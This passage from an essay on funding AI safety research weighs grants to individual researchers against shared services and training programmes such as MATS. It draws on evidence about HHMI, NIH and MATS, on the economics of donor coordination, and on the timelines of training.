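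The study followed 73 HHMI investigators and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. It weighted the two groups to make their records similar, then compared how their output changed once the HHMI scientists were appointed. HHMI's support appeared to raise the number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also produced more flops, as you would expect if they were taking more risks.

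Weighting can correct only for differences the researchers can see, such as past publications. HHMI's selectors may have noticed promise that the data did not show, in which case some of the later success would have happened anyway. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* calls the effect perhaps too good to be true and questions whether a method designed for a small elite can be scaled up.

MIRA, a broader NIH scheme that supports a researcher's whole programme of work instead of a single project, has had more modest results. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024), an NIH official reported that after six years its recipients' citations were slightly better than those of matched scientists with project grants. Such freedom can also be expensive. According to the NIH, 35 of its Pioneer awards, which also back individuals, cost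 $87.5 million. The same sum would have paid for 64 to 100 ordinary project grants, so each Pioneer award had to do about two to three times as much good to match them.

None of these programmes tests independent research in Hobbhahn's sense. HHMI's scientists work at universities and research institutes, with laboratories, students and colleagues. The study supports giving talented people time and freedom, but it does not suggest that these are enough, and a six-month stipend for an independent AI safety researcher provides only the freedom.

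### Why donors may pay too little for services

The service in the break-even example adds $1.8 million worth of research a year. Suppose it costs $1 million, and six donors each fund 100 of the 600 researchers. Each donor's grantees gain $300,000 worth of work, so a donor who considers only them will refuse to pay the full $1 million. If all six donors reason this way, the service closes, even though each could have paid about $167,000 for that $300,000 worth of work.

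One dominant donor can avoid this problem. Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the field's recorded funding in 2025. A donor paying for that share of these researchers would gain about $1.3 million from the service and could justify buying it alone. Coefficient's share is expected to fall to 54% in 2026, and a donor with that share would gain $972,000, slightly too little to justify buying the service alone. New donors can therefore make shared services harder to fund, unless they split the cost, as Lightcone Commons allows.

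Few donors are this narrow in practice, and many care about the whole field. But even they have a reason to prefer a research group to a forum, because the group can send them a list of its papers, while the forum can only point to papers it may have helped with.

### Why they may pay too much for training

Training programmes can easily count how many people they trained and how many found jobs. But if the number of jobs is fixed, a fellow who gets one takes it from somebody else, so a programme can report excellent results while the number of working researchers stays the same.

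The jobs also cost far more than the training. MATS runs three programmes a year. With 120 fellows in each, at $40,800 per fellow, it would spend about $14.7 million a year. If 80% of them then wanted to work on AI safety, at $150,000 a year each, employing them would cost another $43 million a year, and the next year's fellows would add the same again. AI companies and governments will pay for some of them. Donors can probably afford the rest while their giving is growing as fast as it did in 2026, but not for long if it stops growing.

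Competition for places is strong, with Larkin citing acceptance rates of about 3–10% for the selective full-time programmes and closer to 20% for part-time remote ones. These rates exaggerate the number of people trying to enter the field, because the same person may apply to several programmes, so they don't prove that the field has too many good candidates.

Funders have had trouble finding good projects even though many people are trying to enter the field. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical research at Open Philanthropy, said its staff had looked for opportunities they were missing and were "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent projects were ready for funding. EA Funds sees plenty of ways to find and train people but far fewer ways to start organisations. Both observations fit Coefficient Giving's view that the field is short of founders. If that view is right, helping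 founders would reduce the number of people waiting to enter the field, whereas another introductory course would increase it.

MATS has begun to adjust by interviewing employers about what they need and adding a track for people who want to found organisations. It describes the interview results as impressions, not a quantitative study. Its first 500 or so alumni started more than 30 organisations and teams. At that rate, 360 fellows a year would start about 22, which would have to employ an average of 13 people each to absorb the 288 fellows who wanted jobs in the field. Some would grow much larger, as Apollo has, but many would stay small or close.

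### Programmes that pay individuals

Some of the money donors give to infrastructure goes to individuals, so many donors do not face a strict choice between the two. BlueDot Impact, for example, runs courses and also makes small grants. AI Safety Camp's budget for its eleventh camp set aside up to $230,000 of a possible $300,000 for stipends of $1,000 to $1,500 each.

The MATS Residency pays people $155,000 to $285,000 a year to pursue their own research for 6 to 24 months, according to Larkin's guide. Residents have advisers and no fixed limit on computing, so they avoid much of the isolation and insecurity that Hobbhahn associates with independent work. But at the midpoint of the pay range, one resident costs almost three times as much as one of the researchers in Arb's calculation. MATS will also take at most 30 residents a year, which gives it more control over who gets support.

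People also move between the two categories. One of Timaeus's founders trained at MATS before regrantors paid for the team's first project, and Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Such people benefit from both uses of money, because training can bring them to donors' attention and grants then pay for their first projects.

### Conditions that favour each use

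A shared service is the better choice when many researchers already use it, they have no good substitute, and the next researcher a donor could fund is much weaker than the average. The service should also be able to use more money. AI Safety Camp looks like a bargain on Arb's figures, but it asked for no more than $180,000 for its twelfth edition, so a donor with $5 million would have to fund something else as well.

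Funding an individual makes more sense when the person has already done good work, especially in a direction that existing organisations neglect. It is also safer when nobody can say what a proposed service would add. A poorly chosen building can cost donors money for much longer than a poor grant to one researcher, which ends after a year. The researcher still needs contact with critics and colleagues, and a grant can pay for this through travel or a desk in a shared office.

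The value of funding training depends largely on who pays the new researchers afterwards. Arb Research points out that if a government or company hires them, the donor gets their later work for free. If the donor must pay their salaries, they compete for that money with researchers who already have a track record. Arb therefore suggests that donors who are short of money concentrate on established researchers, and that those with more money than good projects to fund help train new ones.

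The choice also depends on how soon a donor expects AI to become dangerous, because training takes time to produce results. Someone who joins MATS in January 2027 and stays for a 12-month extension will not be looking for a permanent job until spring 2028. A donor who expects the most important decisions about AI to come before then would do better to fund people who can start work now.
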